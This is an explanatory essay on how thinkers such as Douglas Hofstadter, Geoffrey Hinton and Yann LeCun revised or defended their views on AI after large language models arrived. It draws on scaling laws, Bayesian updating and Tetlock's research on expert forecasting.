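# How Public Intellectuals Updated Their Views After Large Language Models Appeared

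## Language models, predictions and what counts as changing one's mind

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Between 2020 and 2024 they began to write passable essays, answer exam questions and hold conversations on almost any subject, which many well-known scientists, philosophers, economists and journalists had described as far off or impossible. Some of these people then publicly revised their views, while others saw no reason to. Judging either response requires knowing what the programs could do at each date and exactly what each person had claimed about them.

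### What a language model is, and what scaling means

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, engineers run text through a neural network, have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and then adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. They repeat this over billions of words. The finished model can continue any text a user supplies, so it can answer a question by continuing the text with an answer.

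Engineers score a model by its loss, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. Lower is better. Scaling means lowering the loss, and so making the model more capable, by training it with more parameters, more text and more computation. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how well this works. Most of them worked at OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT models. They trained many networks, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as each ingredient grew, provided the other two did not run short. The layout of the network (whether it was deep or wide, for instance) hardly mattered. For the number of parameters, N, the curve was

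$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, that they fitted to their data. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. That sounds feeble, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent account of deep learning theory, makes the same general point: huge multiplications of computing power can buy only modest reductions in loss. But small reductions add up. At 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in ten for the correct next token. At 175 billion it gives 1.6, or about one in five.

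Anyone who read Kaplan and colleagues' paper when it came out could have extended its curve to a model a hundred times larger. They expected larger models to do better, though they noted that the curve must eventually flatten. But their formula did not predict which tasks a model would become able to do as its guesses improved from one in ten to one in five. Most of the surprises of the following years were about these new abilities.

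### From GPT-3 to late 2026

Before GPT-3, engineers usually retrained a language model on thousands of examples for each new task. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI guessed that larger models would be better at picking up a task from a few examples in the user's own text, just as the loss had improved with scale. They soon tested this by training eight models of increasing size, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Larger models did better on most tasks. GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic and unscramble words. Given an invented verb, "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it produced a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes".

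In one test, Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines from a news site, had models of different sizes write a short article for each, and asked about 80 Americans per model to tell these articles from the human originals. Readers judged correctly 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy generally fell as the models got larger, though one mid-sized model was easier to spot than a smaller one. GPT-3 still did badly on some other tests, including several of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

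GPT-3 surprised specialists too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses the word "surprising" in its discussion of GPT-3, and participants at a workshop reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a bigger model and more text. Several expected the trend to continue well past GPT-3.

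Most people first encountered these models after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March 2023, and several of the best-known changes of mind came in the next few months.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of its reasoning models. Engineers train these models by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards for success, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This gave them something new to scale, because o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to work on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the strongest American high school mathematicians, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024)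 reports an average score of 12% for GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4, and 74% for o1. The model also beat experts with doctorates on a set of difficult science questions, though OpenAI cautioned that it was better only at some of the problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

School exams are no longer a useful test of the strongest systems. As of December 2026, the leading models carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to settle for decades.

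### Four questions that look like one

A remark such as "AI is overhyped" may express a belief about what AI systems can do now, when they will do more, whether they understand anything or are conscious, or how they will affect the economy and human safety.

Testing can in principle settle what a system can do, but people argue over whether the tests are fair. Brown and colleagues worried that GPT-3's training text contained some of the test questions, and a bug had kept them from removing them all. They rebuilt each test without the suspect questions and compared the scores. On most tests the difference was negligible. On a few they found signs of inflated results and marked those results with an asterisk.

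Predictions about when systems will become more capable need a date and a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true. "Not in my lifetime" gives a rough date but usually comes without a resolution criterion.

Test scores do much less to settle whether a system understands. Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" for what GPT-3 did with its examples, but noted in a footnote that the term left open whether the model was learning a new task or recognising a pattern from its training. Two people can agree on every score in the paper and still disagree about which it was doing.

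The effects of language models on output, jobs and safety depend on many things besides the models, including how quickly firms adopt them, what the law permits and what people use them for. A claim about these effects can therefore be wrong even if every claim about capability behind it is correct, and it can take years to check.

A person may therefore update on one question and leave the others alone without inconsistency. This is difficult in practice because many thinkers had linked the questions in an argument. Imagine a critic who wrote in 2019 that no program would produce a competent essay, because competent essays require understanding and programs have none. ChatGPT then produces competent essays. The critic must give up the claim that competent essays require understanding, give up the claim that programs have none, or deny that the essays are competent. Logic alone does not determine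 which. A critic who replies that the program "still doesn't understand" has kept one premise but abandoned the argument. If the same critic had said in 2019 only that programs do not understand, and made no forecast about essays, the critic would have no claim to retract.

### Priors, base rates and Bayes' rule

Forecasters have a vocabulary for this. A prior is the probability a person gave to a claim before some new evidence arrived. A base rate, which often supplies the prior, is how frequently something has happened in similar past cases. An update is a change in belief in response to evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how large the update should be:

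posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose it rains one night in five in some town, and the pavement is wet in the morning after 90% of rainy nights and, because of early street sweeping, after 10% of dry ones.

Say the prior odds that it rained last night are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If the pavement has a 0.9 probability of being wet after rain and 0.1 otherwise, the likelihood ratio of a wet pavement is 9. Seeing one therefore raises the odds of rain to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%.

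The same event can rightly change one person's opinion a lot and another's not at all, because their likelihood ratios differ. Someone who thought a machine without understanding was about as likely to write fluent essays as a machine with it has a ratio near 1, so ChatGPT should not change their opinion about whether machines understand. Someone who thought a machine without understanding could hardly ever write a fluent essay should change their opinion a lot. People seldom write down their likelihood ratios beforehand, and afterward it is tempting to conclude that one's ratio was 1 all along.

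### How experts defend failed predictions

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent about twenty years studying that temptation. According to Brand's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), he had watched political advisers on both left and right explain away their mistakes about Gorbachev and the collapse of the Soviet Union. So he began recording and scoring predictions. By 2003 he had collected more than 82,000 of them from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

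For a typical question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome an equal chance, though they did beat Berkeley undergraduates, who did very badly. Simple rules that extended the recent past into the future beat the experts. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock said in the radio interview behind Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

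That result about simple rules needs care when applied to AI. In politics, extending the recent past mostly means predicting little change. Language models had recently been improving quickly, so "expect things to go on as before" could mean either that machines would stay about as limited as they were or that they would keep improving at the same pace. A person could defend either of these opposite forecasts as the cautious choice.

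When a prediction failed, the experts had explanations. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review titled *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven, here with the form each might take in an argument about AI:

- The test was flawed: an exam score does not measure what the forecast was about.
- An unlikely outside shock intervened: nobody could have foreseen so much spending on computing.
- It was a close call, so the forecast was almost right.
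- The forecast was right and only the timing was off: the breakthrough, or the crash, is still coming.
- The future is hopelessly unpredictable, and a miss means nothing.
- It was the right mistake: wrong, but on the safe side.
- It was just bad luck.

Tetlock's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, shows two of these in the argument over Iraq's missing weapons of mass destruction. Some supporters of the 2003 invasion asked for patience, saying the weapons would turn up. Others admitted the error but said overestimating Saddam Hussein had been prudent.

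Any of these defences may be true in a particular case, and a good many AI forecasts probably were wrong only about timing. Tetlock tested whether the excuses deserved credit by adjusting the scores. LeCompte reports that partial credit for near misses helped the worst forecasters catch up, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap. Collins adds that experts often asked for leniency when their own predictions had nearly come true, but almost none extended it to rivals in the same position, so whether an expert gives rivals the same leniency is a useful test of sincerity.

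People's style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their beliefs did. Tetlock, borrowing terms from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, distinguished hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, from foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better at both forecasting and updating. When events went against them, foxes moved 59% of the distance Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs 19%. In the rain example, where the rule calls for a move from 20% to 69%, a fox would move to about 49% and a hedgehog to about 29%. When events went their way, hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance and foxes 60%.

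Being willing to change one's mind does not guarantee accuracy. Tetlock asked some of his experts to give probabilities to many detailed scenarios in which Canada did or did not break up. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they averaged 1.58, and 2.09 for the foxes, because picturing a scenario in detail made it seem more likely. People who read many detailed stories about the future of AI in 2023 were exposed to the same effect, so a dramatic change of view can be an overreaction.

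### Evidence of a change of mind, and who supplies it

Memory is unreliable evidence of what people predicted or whether they changed their minds. Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. A claim to have changed one's mind, or never to have needed to, therefore requires dated statements on the same question from before and after the evidence appeared. Silence after a failed prediction doesn't show whether someone changed their mind. The claim also requires a stated reason, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person gave up the original argument, noticed a mistaken assumption separate from it, or followed the crowd.

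Even good evidence about individuals can mislead about people in general, because those who announce a change of mind are not a random sample. Suppose 100 commentators doubted language models and 20 of them changed their minds. If half of those 20 write an essay about it, and only one in twenty of the other 80 writes that nothing has changed, a reader will find ten essays announcing a change of mind and four announcing none. The reader would conclude that most of the doubters had changed their minds, when only a fifth had.

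Other pressures run the opposite way. Television producers and editors like confident pundits, and LeCompte notes that Tetlock found a link between overconfidence and media prominence, so the people with the most quotable predictions may well be the least inclined to revise them. Few experts volunteer to have their forecasts scored, either. *Book review expert political judgment* (2019) quotes Tetlock's remark that anyone living comfortably without such scrutiny would have to be "exceptionally honest or masochistic" to invite it. The two distortions may not cancel out, and nobody knows how large they are, so a collection of famous cases can show how particular arguments fared but not what share of experts changed their minds. Estimating that share requires groups whose members gave their answers before the outcome was known, such as the participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose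 organisers kept a record of the forecasts, including the ones people would rather have forgotten.

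## Douglas Hofstadter and the theory of what thinking requires

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has spent much of his life studying how a physical object can have thoughts. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) won a Pulitzer Prize and drew many young readers into artificial intelligence. For decades he doubted that machines would think any time soon. He set out the theory behind this doubt long before anyone built a large language model, so comparing the theory with his later statements shows which parts he gave up.

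### Loops, levels and analogies

The theory grew out of a proof that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Mathematicians had tried to keep self-reference out of their formal systems because it led to paradoxes. Gödel brought it back by giving every formula and every proof in such a system a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about formulas. He then constructed a formula, G, which under this code means that the system contains no proof of G. If the system proved G, G would be false. A system that proves only true statements therefore cannot prove G, and so G is true.

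Hofstadter thought that brains did something similar, as he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter* (2023). At one level a brain is a collection of molecules obeying chemistry. At another, patterns of activity among its cells stand for things in the world, and one of these patterns stands for the brain's owner. The cells produce this self-model, which affects what the cells do next. Hofstadter called this kind of circle a strange loop and held that the word "I" refers to one. According to Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* (2007), he was disappointed that readers had not read the 1979 book as an explanation of consciousness. He argued the case again in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007).

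Hofstadter explained the self as a strange loop and most everyday thinking as analogy. He liked to study analogy in small puzzles, such as "If ABC changes to ABD, what does XYZ change to?" The obvious rule, "replace the last letter with the next one", fails because nothing follows Z. Some people answer XYD, which is correct but dull. Others notice that Z is at the end of the alphabet as A is at the beginning, so they reverse the rule, replace the first letter with the one before it, and answer WYZ. To find that answer, a person has to see what matters and ignore the rest, which is roughly what Hofstadter meant by intelligence.

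Hofstadter also had a view about meaning that became important later. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, some of them very funny, and he wondered how it differed from him. He decided that symbols have meaning when they systematically track things in the world over a long time, which his program's words did not do.

Hofstadter's theory does not rule out thinking machines. He regarded philosophers who called them impossible, such as John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, as opponents, and he never shared the linguist Noam Chomsky's kind of objection in principle. But he expected such machines to be difficult to build. In a 2002 essay, *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye*, he wrote that he did not expect full human intelligence to "emerge from something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain". He called this a faith, and most of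 his forecasts depended on it.

### Chess, Chopin and Google Translate

Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought only a program with general intelligence could play that well, and such a program would be as moody as a person. If invited to play, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

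Hofstadter based his prediction about chess partly on the work of his friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player who had studied how experts choose moves. Experts recognise the type of position they are in and the type of plan it calls for, whereas the programs of the 1970s searched through enormous numbers of possible moves and played like good amateurs. Hearst concluded that programs would never reach the top without the ability to recognise such patterns. But computers became much faster, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching.

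Hofstadter later admitted that he had been "dead wrong". In the 2002 essay, he explained that chess had turned out to be "more mechanical than we had realized". This explanation is reasonable and does not change his theory of loops and analogies. But his prediction also assumed that playing chess at the highest level requires thinking. The theory gave him no way to check that assumption, which rested on his judgment that chess was hard enough.

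Machine-composed music upset Hofstadter more. In 1979 he had written that a program could not compose like Chopin or Bach without living something like a human life, and he later said he would have staked his life on it. In the 1990s he came across EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that analysed a composer's works and recombined their patterns into new pieces. He played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on his piano, and it troubled him deeply. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, he had a pianist play one real Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and many of the faculty mistook EMI's for the real one.

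By 2018 Hofstadter was criticizing machine translation. In an essay in The Atlantic that year, he tested Google Translate on texts including a Chinese memoir about the scholar Qian Zhongshu. It translated a statement that Qian still supervised graduate students as "He is still a graduate student", as reproduced in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate*. The program also seems to have mistaken the *shu* in Zhongshu for the ordinary word *shu*, "book". A translator with any picture of the man would have noticed that something was wrong. Hofstadter concluded that the program did not even know "that words stand for things", in a passage David Brooks quotes in *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed* (2023).

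*Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a blog post that judged Hofstadter's essay badly wrong in places, agreed that much of its criticism was accurate and that the program did not usually match even good human translators. The essay was sound as a report on the Google Translate of 2018. Whether the program's errors showed what such programs would always lack was a separate question. By 2023 Hofstadter himself listed translation among the things machines had become better and better at.

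### What do fried eggs eat for breakfast?

Hofstadter began his 2022 essay in The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, by admitting that he had never expected or wished to see AI's achievements in fluent prose, Go and protein folding in his lifetime. He then described nonsensical questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3. When asked when Egypt had been moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, GPT-3 gave the date 13 October 2017. It also said that fried eggs typically have toast and fruit for breakfast.

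Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought there were no concepts behind its prose, only a huge amount of absorbed text, and that most people missed this because they asked easy questions. He allowed that a system combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might one day recognise absurd questions. He thought consciousness would also require a system to know itself as well as a person does. He wrote that this was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to it because his record at prediction was not impressive.

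Critics tested the claim within days. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a user of the forum LessWrong called rictic told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer real questions normally, then gave it the same kind of questions. He tossed a coin to decide whether each would be real or absurd. On his first and only attempt, GPT-3 reliably told the two apart. One commenter likened its earlier answers to nonsense questions to a student bluffing through an exam. GPT-3 had been trained to continue text, and in most transcripts of questions and answers every question gets an answer, so it tends to answer nonsense too, and one silly answer makes further silly answers more likely.

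Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not the unusual ones made sense. He added a third permitted answer, "I don't know", and gave GPT-3 three examples to imitate. It then answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, a sensible question, since there are nine muses and eight planets. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco, which reached Europe some seven centuries after his death. It correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but gave the same answer for 7 April. Davis judged it better than chance on a very small sample but "certainly not reliable".

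A commenter on rictic's post explained the difficulty using priors. Suppose one question in 10,000 is nonsense. To become 80% confident that a given question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000. If the reader is told to expect nonsense, the prior might rise to one in three, and a ratio of 8 is enough. A crude clue, such as finding "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, could supply that. So rictic's prompt gave GPT-3 permission to object and also made the task far easier.

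The two experiments together show that GPT-3 had a patchy ability to detect nonsense, which it did not use unless prompted. Hofstadter's claim that it had "no concepts" was too strong, but he was right that its fluency hid large gaps, which people who asked it only sensible questions would have missed.

The gaps then closed quickly. Commenters reported that ChatGPT, released about six months later, handled his questions without any special prompt, and *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* found that GPT-4 correctly answered the ones tested. These were informal checks, and OpenAI had by then trained its models with human feedback, which may have taught them to challenge a false premise. Still, ChatGPT handled the questions without eyes or hands.

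### What collapsed

Hofstadter's interview with Kim appeared on 29 June 2023, about a year after the Economist essay. He told her that he had grown up with computers so rigid that a single typing error ruined a program. He had seen artificial intelligence as the art of making rigid things act fluidly, and had thought it would take hundreds of years to come close to a human mind. Then computers beat the best human players at chess, and later at Go, and machines began to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. He called it traumatic to watch "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

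He then applied his old account of meaning to the new systems. They still made absurd mistakes, such as ChatGPT's recent "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails for n = 1. But most of their output was coherent and matched the world consistently enough that he felt he had "to start assigning meaning to the symbols that they're using". He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, ideas implied thinking, and thinking implied some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far down it the systems were.

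This part of the change got less attention than Hofstadter's fear. In 2022 he said GPT-3 had no concepts because its answers did not track reality, and in 2023 he granted GPT-4 some meaning because its answers mostly did. He applied the same standard to new evidence, which is how an update should work. His step from meaning to consciousness fits less well with his 2022 view that even a system with flexible concepts would not be conscious until it knew itself thoroughly.

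Hofstadter said he feared that humans might soon be as far below AI systems as cockroaches are below humans. When people asked what he meant by "soon", he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He thought about it practically every day, and it depressed him. When asked for a historical parallel, he said "Fire". He also mentioned an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the development of neural networks, said that part of him regretted his life's work.

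Brooks, a New York Times columnist, learned of the interview from a newsletter and telephoned Hofstadter, whose 2018 essay on translation he had enjoyed. Brooks usually discounted technology executives' promises of human-level machines because he thought the executives did not understand human minds, but he could not say that about Hofstadter. His column of 13 July 2023 quoted Hofstadter as saying that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me". Hofstadter gave the example of recognising "sour grapes", as when someone hears that you did not read his article and answers that he never wanted you to read it anyway. People recognise this at once. Hofstadter said that AI could not do so reliably two years earlier, and now did it all the time.

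Brooks admitted that he reacted by wanting to wall off the feeling, subjective part of the mind as something no machine would ever copy. But he had little new evidence about machines beyond Hofstadter's testimony. Other people had cited Hofstadter as an authority on what the models lacked, which gave them some reason to listen when he changed his mind. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post by the writer Gwern, his earlier criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had circulated widely, while the interview at first went almost unnoticed.

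### A network that fires in one direction

Hofstadter was most surprised that anything deep could come out of a language model, because its neurons fire in only one direction. He told Kim that he would never have thought it possible, and added that this only showed he was naive.

Hofstadter was right that the network itself has no loops. Each token enters as a list of numbers, which a fixed series of layers transforms in turn, and no layer sends anything back to an earlier one. In a brain, signals run in both directions between regions. Hofstadter had built his theory of mind on loops, so a machine that could think without them was very bad news for him.

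The usual technical reply is that the network is only part of the system. It produces one token, the program adds that token to the text, and the whole text goes through the network again:

$$x_{t+1} \sim f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

Here f is the network, each x is a token, and ∼ means that the program draws the next token from the probabilities f assigns. There is no loop inside f, but each output becomes part of the next input, so the whole process loops and can run for as many steps as the answer needs. In *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues showed that a simplified transformer is equivalent to a recurrent neural network, an older type of network that passes a memory from each step to the next.

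It is debatable how much of a loop this is. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each step adds fewer than 16 bits to the text, which is tiny compared with the millions of numbers the network computes to choose the token. The program also stores many of those numbers for reuse, but it could recompute them from the text, so storing them saves work without adding information. A person who writes one word at a time and rereads the page before choosing the next is in a similar position. Plenty of thinking happens that way, and reasoning models such as o1 depend on it.

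Feedback alone does not produce Hofstadter's strange loop, though, because that requires a system to contain a model of itself. A thermostat has feedback but no such model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when young, accordingly did not count the rereading as a strange loop. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, he argued that the AI systems of 2026 outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can discuss themselves because they learned to discuss everything, including Pokémon and plate tectonics. He compared this with general-purpose computers, which can run a program that takes its own code as input even though no engineer had to add that ability.

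Aaronson considered the obvious defence of Hofstadter's theory, that a strange loop emerges in language models without anyone putting it there. Hofstadter had never claimed that engineers must build one in by hand. But this defence makes the theory useless for prediction. If loops appear by themselves whenever a system gets good enough at predicting text, the theory gave nobody a reason in 2019 to expect that larger language models would fall short. Aaronson wanted the idea that conversational intelligence needs explicit self-reference to be respectfully abandoned, like geocentrism. He left open whether Hofstadter might still be right about consciousness.

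### Terrified in 2014

It would be easy to tell this as the story of a sceptic whom ChatGPT converted. The dates do not support it.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter, opens her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* with a meeting at Google in May 2014. About twenty engineers had come to hear him, several of them drawn into the field by *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He told them, "I am terrified. Terrified," which seemed to puzzle them. As Mitchell understood it, he was less afraid of dangerous machines than of the possibility that a "bag of tricks" might be enough to produce what he valued most in people, so that Chopin's depth would turn out to be easy to reproduce. He was very sceptical of forecasts of superhuman machines, but worried that they were wrong only about the timing.

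Hofstadter's worry was older still, and he had organised symposia on the subject at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. He told the science journalist John Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that around 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether intelligent machines would count as humanity's descendants. A few years later he changed the date in the title to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

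Those three dates show how his view changed better than the interview does. He had long believed that machines might replace people, and hated the thought. His estimate of when this might happen moved four centuries closer in the 1990s and another six decades closer later. His fear that intelligence might be easy to produce was in print by 2002, but his most widely read essays, on Google Translate and GPT-3, dealt mainly with the machines' mistakes.

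He went on writing such essays after the interview. In July 2023 The Atlantic published his reaction to a text in which GPT-4, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called the text "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). He was baffled that intelligent friends let opaque systems do their intellectual work. He argued that treating systems with no experience of the world outside text as reliable authorities would damage society's ability to know what is true.

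Hofstadter could consistently believe that GPT-4 thinks to some degree and that it is a bad source on his motives in the 1970s. But in the essay he also described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away", which is hard to reconcile with his talk on the podcast, days before, of ideas behind the symbols. He seems to have been of two minds, and either the podcast or the essay alone would have given readers the wrong impression.

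His 2025 statements show the same division. When Horgan asked whether ChatGPT still scared him, Hofstadter said that all of today's AI did. He compared humanity to a driver who meets thick fog and presses the accelerator for fun, and he thought an explosion of machine intelligence "very possible". But he also stood by *I Am a Strange Loop*, which he believes contains the essence of the explanation of consciousness.

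Yet he has no patience with people who believe that a conscious machine already exists. Dozens of them had written to him, quoting conversations in which chatbots described their awakening and talked about recursion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, reprinted one of Hofstadter's replies under the title *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* To Hofstadter, the passages sounded like rehashed science fiction, and he found nothing in them that resembled genuine thinking. He blamed the Eliza effect, the tendency to see a mind behind a program's words, named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including joy, suffering and the fear of death.

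That is a stricter standard than the one he had used with Kim, when words that reliably tracked the world were enough to move him towards attributing consciousness. He may have hardened his view, or he may only have been judging some bad prose. He sent his correspondent a piece based on a passage in his 1997 book *Le Ton beau de Marot* to show what he would accept as signs of real thought in a machine. He noted that every model his correspondent had been talking to had been trained on it.

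## Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun draw opposite conclusions

Geoffrey Hinton, whose regrets about his life's work had struck Hofstadter, spent decades developing neural networks while most of his field thought them a dead end. Yann LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the late 1980s and later invented much of the convolutional network, the type of neural network that made computers good at recognising images. They and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In early 2023 Hinton worked at Google and LeCun at Meta, and both companies were building large language models. Hinton concluded from these systems that machines would become more intelligent than people far sooner than he had thought, while LeCun concluded that language models were the wrong way to build intelligent machines.

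### From "2070" to "5 to 20 years"

On 1 May 2023, The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he used to think that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but that he obviously no longer thought so.

Hinton was recalling an earlier estimate, and his recollections varied. In March he had told CBS that the old figure was 20 to 50 years. But a report from November 2015 supports him. The New Yorker reported that Hinton had told the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting that he did not expect human-level AI for decades: "No sooner than 2070."

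Hinton tweeted his new estimate on 3 May 2023: "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." That range runs from 2028 to 2043, so even its latest date is 27 years before the earliest he had previously given. His estimate moved much further than the typical AI researcher's did in surveys from the same period. He also wrote that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people.

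Hinton reasoned partly by extrapolating a trend. He told the Times to compare the AI of five years earlier, before GPT-2 existed, with that of 2023, then "Take the difference and propagate it forwards", which Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* also quotes. But a trend in test scores does not show whether machines will level off near human ability or go past it. Hinton had a second argument for that, about the difference between computers and brains.

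### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton had long assumed that the brain was the better design and that artificial networks would improve as they became more like it. In his last years at Google, he looked for ways to run neural networks on low-power analogue hardware, as brains do. This work made him think about what would be lost by using such hardware.

Everything a digital network has learned is in its parameters, which Hinton calls weights. Digital chips all compute the same result from the same numbers, so engineers can put identical copies of a network on thousands of machines and give each copy different text. Each machine works out how its copy should change every weight to predict its own text better. The machines then average these changes, and every copy applies the average:

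$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Here w is the list of weights, N is the number of copies, g_i is the gradient (the list of changes to the weights) computed from copy i's text, and η is the step size. After one step, every copy has learned from all N texts, although it read only one. Hinton told the BBC in May 2023 that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it.

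People cannot share what they learn by copying connection strengths, because each brain's connections suit its own neurons. A teacher has to produce sentences, and the student has to adjust until he or she would say similar things. Hinton puts the content of a sentence at about 100 bits. With GPT-3's 175 billion weights at 16 bits each, one exchange between copies of the model involves 2.8 trillion bits. Most of those bits are redundant, and engineers have compressed such exchanges several hundredfold with little harm, but even a compressed exchange would carry as much information as tens of millions of sentences.

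He also compared the human brain, which has about 100 trillion connections, with the largest language models, which he thought in May 2023 had a trillion at most. Yet he told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He inferred that backpropagation, the method computers use to calculate the gradient, might be a better learning rule than whatever the brain uses.

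This second argument is weaker than the first, because the model has been trained on far more text than a person could read. LeCun (2024) estimated in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through a language model's training text. Anyone who had done that would know a great deal too. So the model's breadth may come mostly from pooling, which Hinton had already counted, and be weak evidence about the learning rule. Many of the brain's connections also serve sight and movement. The comparison does show that a trillion weights can hold a surprising number of facts.

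Hinton has acknowledged in later lectures that brains face a different problem from models, because brains have many connections and little experience, while models have the reverse. In 2023 he disputed the conclusion that brains therefore learn better from few examples. He argued that a trained model picks up a new task from a handful of examples, as GPT-3 did, and that it should be compared with an adult, who has also had years of preparation.

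The pooling argument does not depend on any exam score, and no later result has weakened it, but it does not imply a date. Hinton based his estimate of "5 to 20 years" on the trend and acknowledged that it was uncertain. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he said in an interview summarised in U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*.

### The radiologists

Hinton had been much more confident in November 2016. At a conference in Toronto he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it completely obvious that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

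Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan. American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology by September 2025, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. But American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. The ten years Hinton had allowed ended in November 2026, and for most of that time employers had struggled to find enough radiologists.

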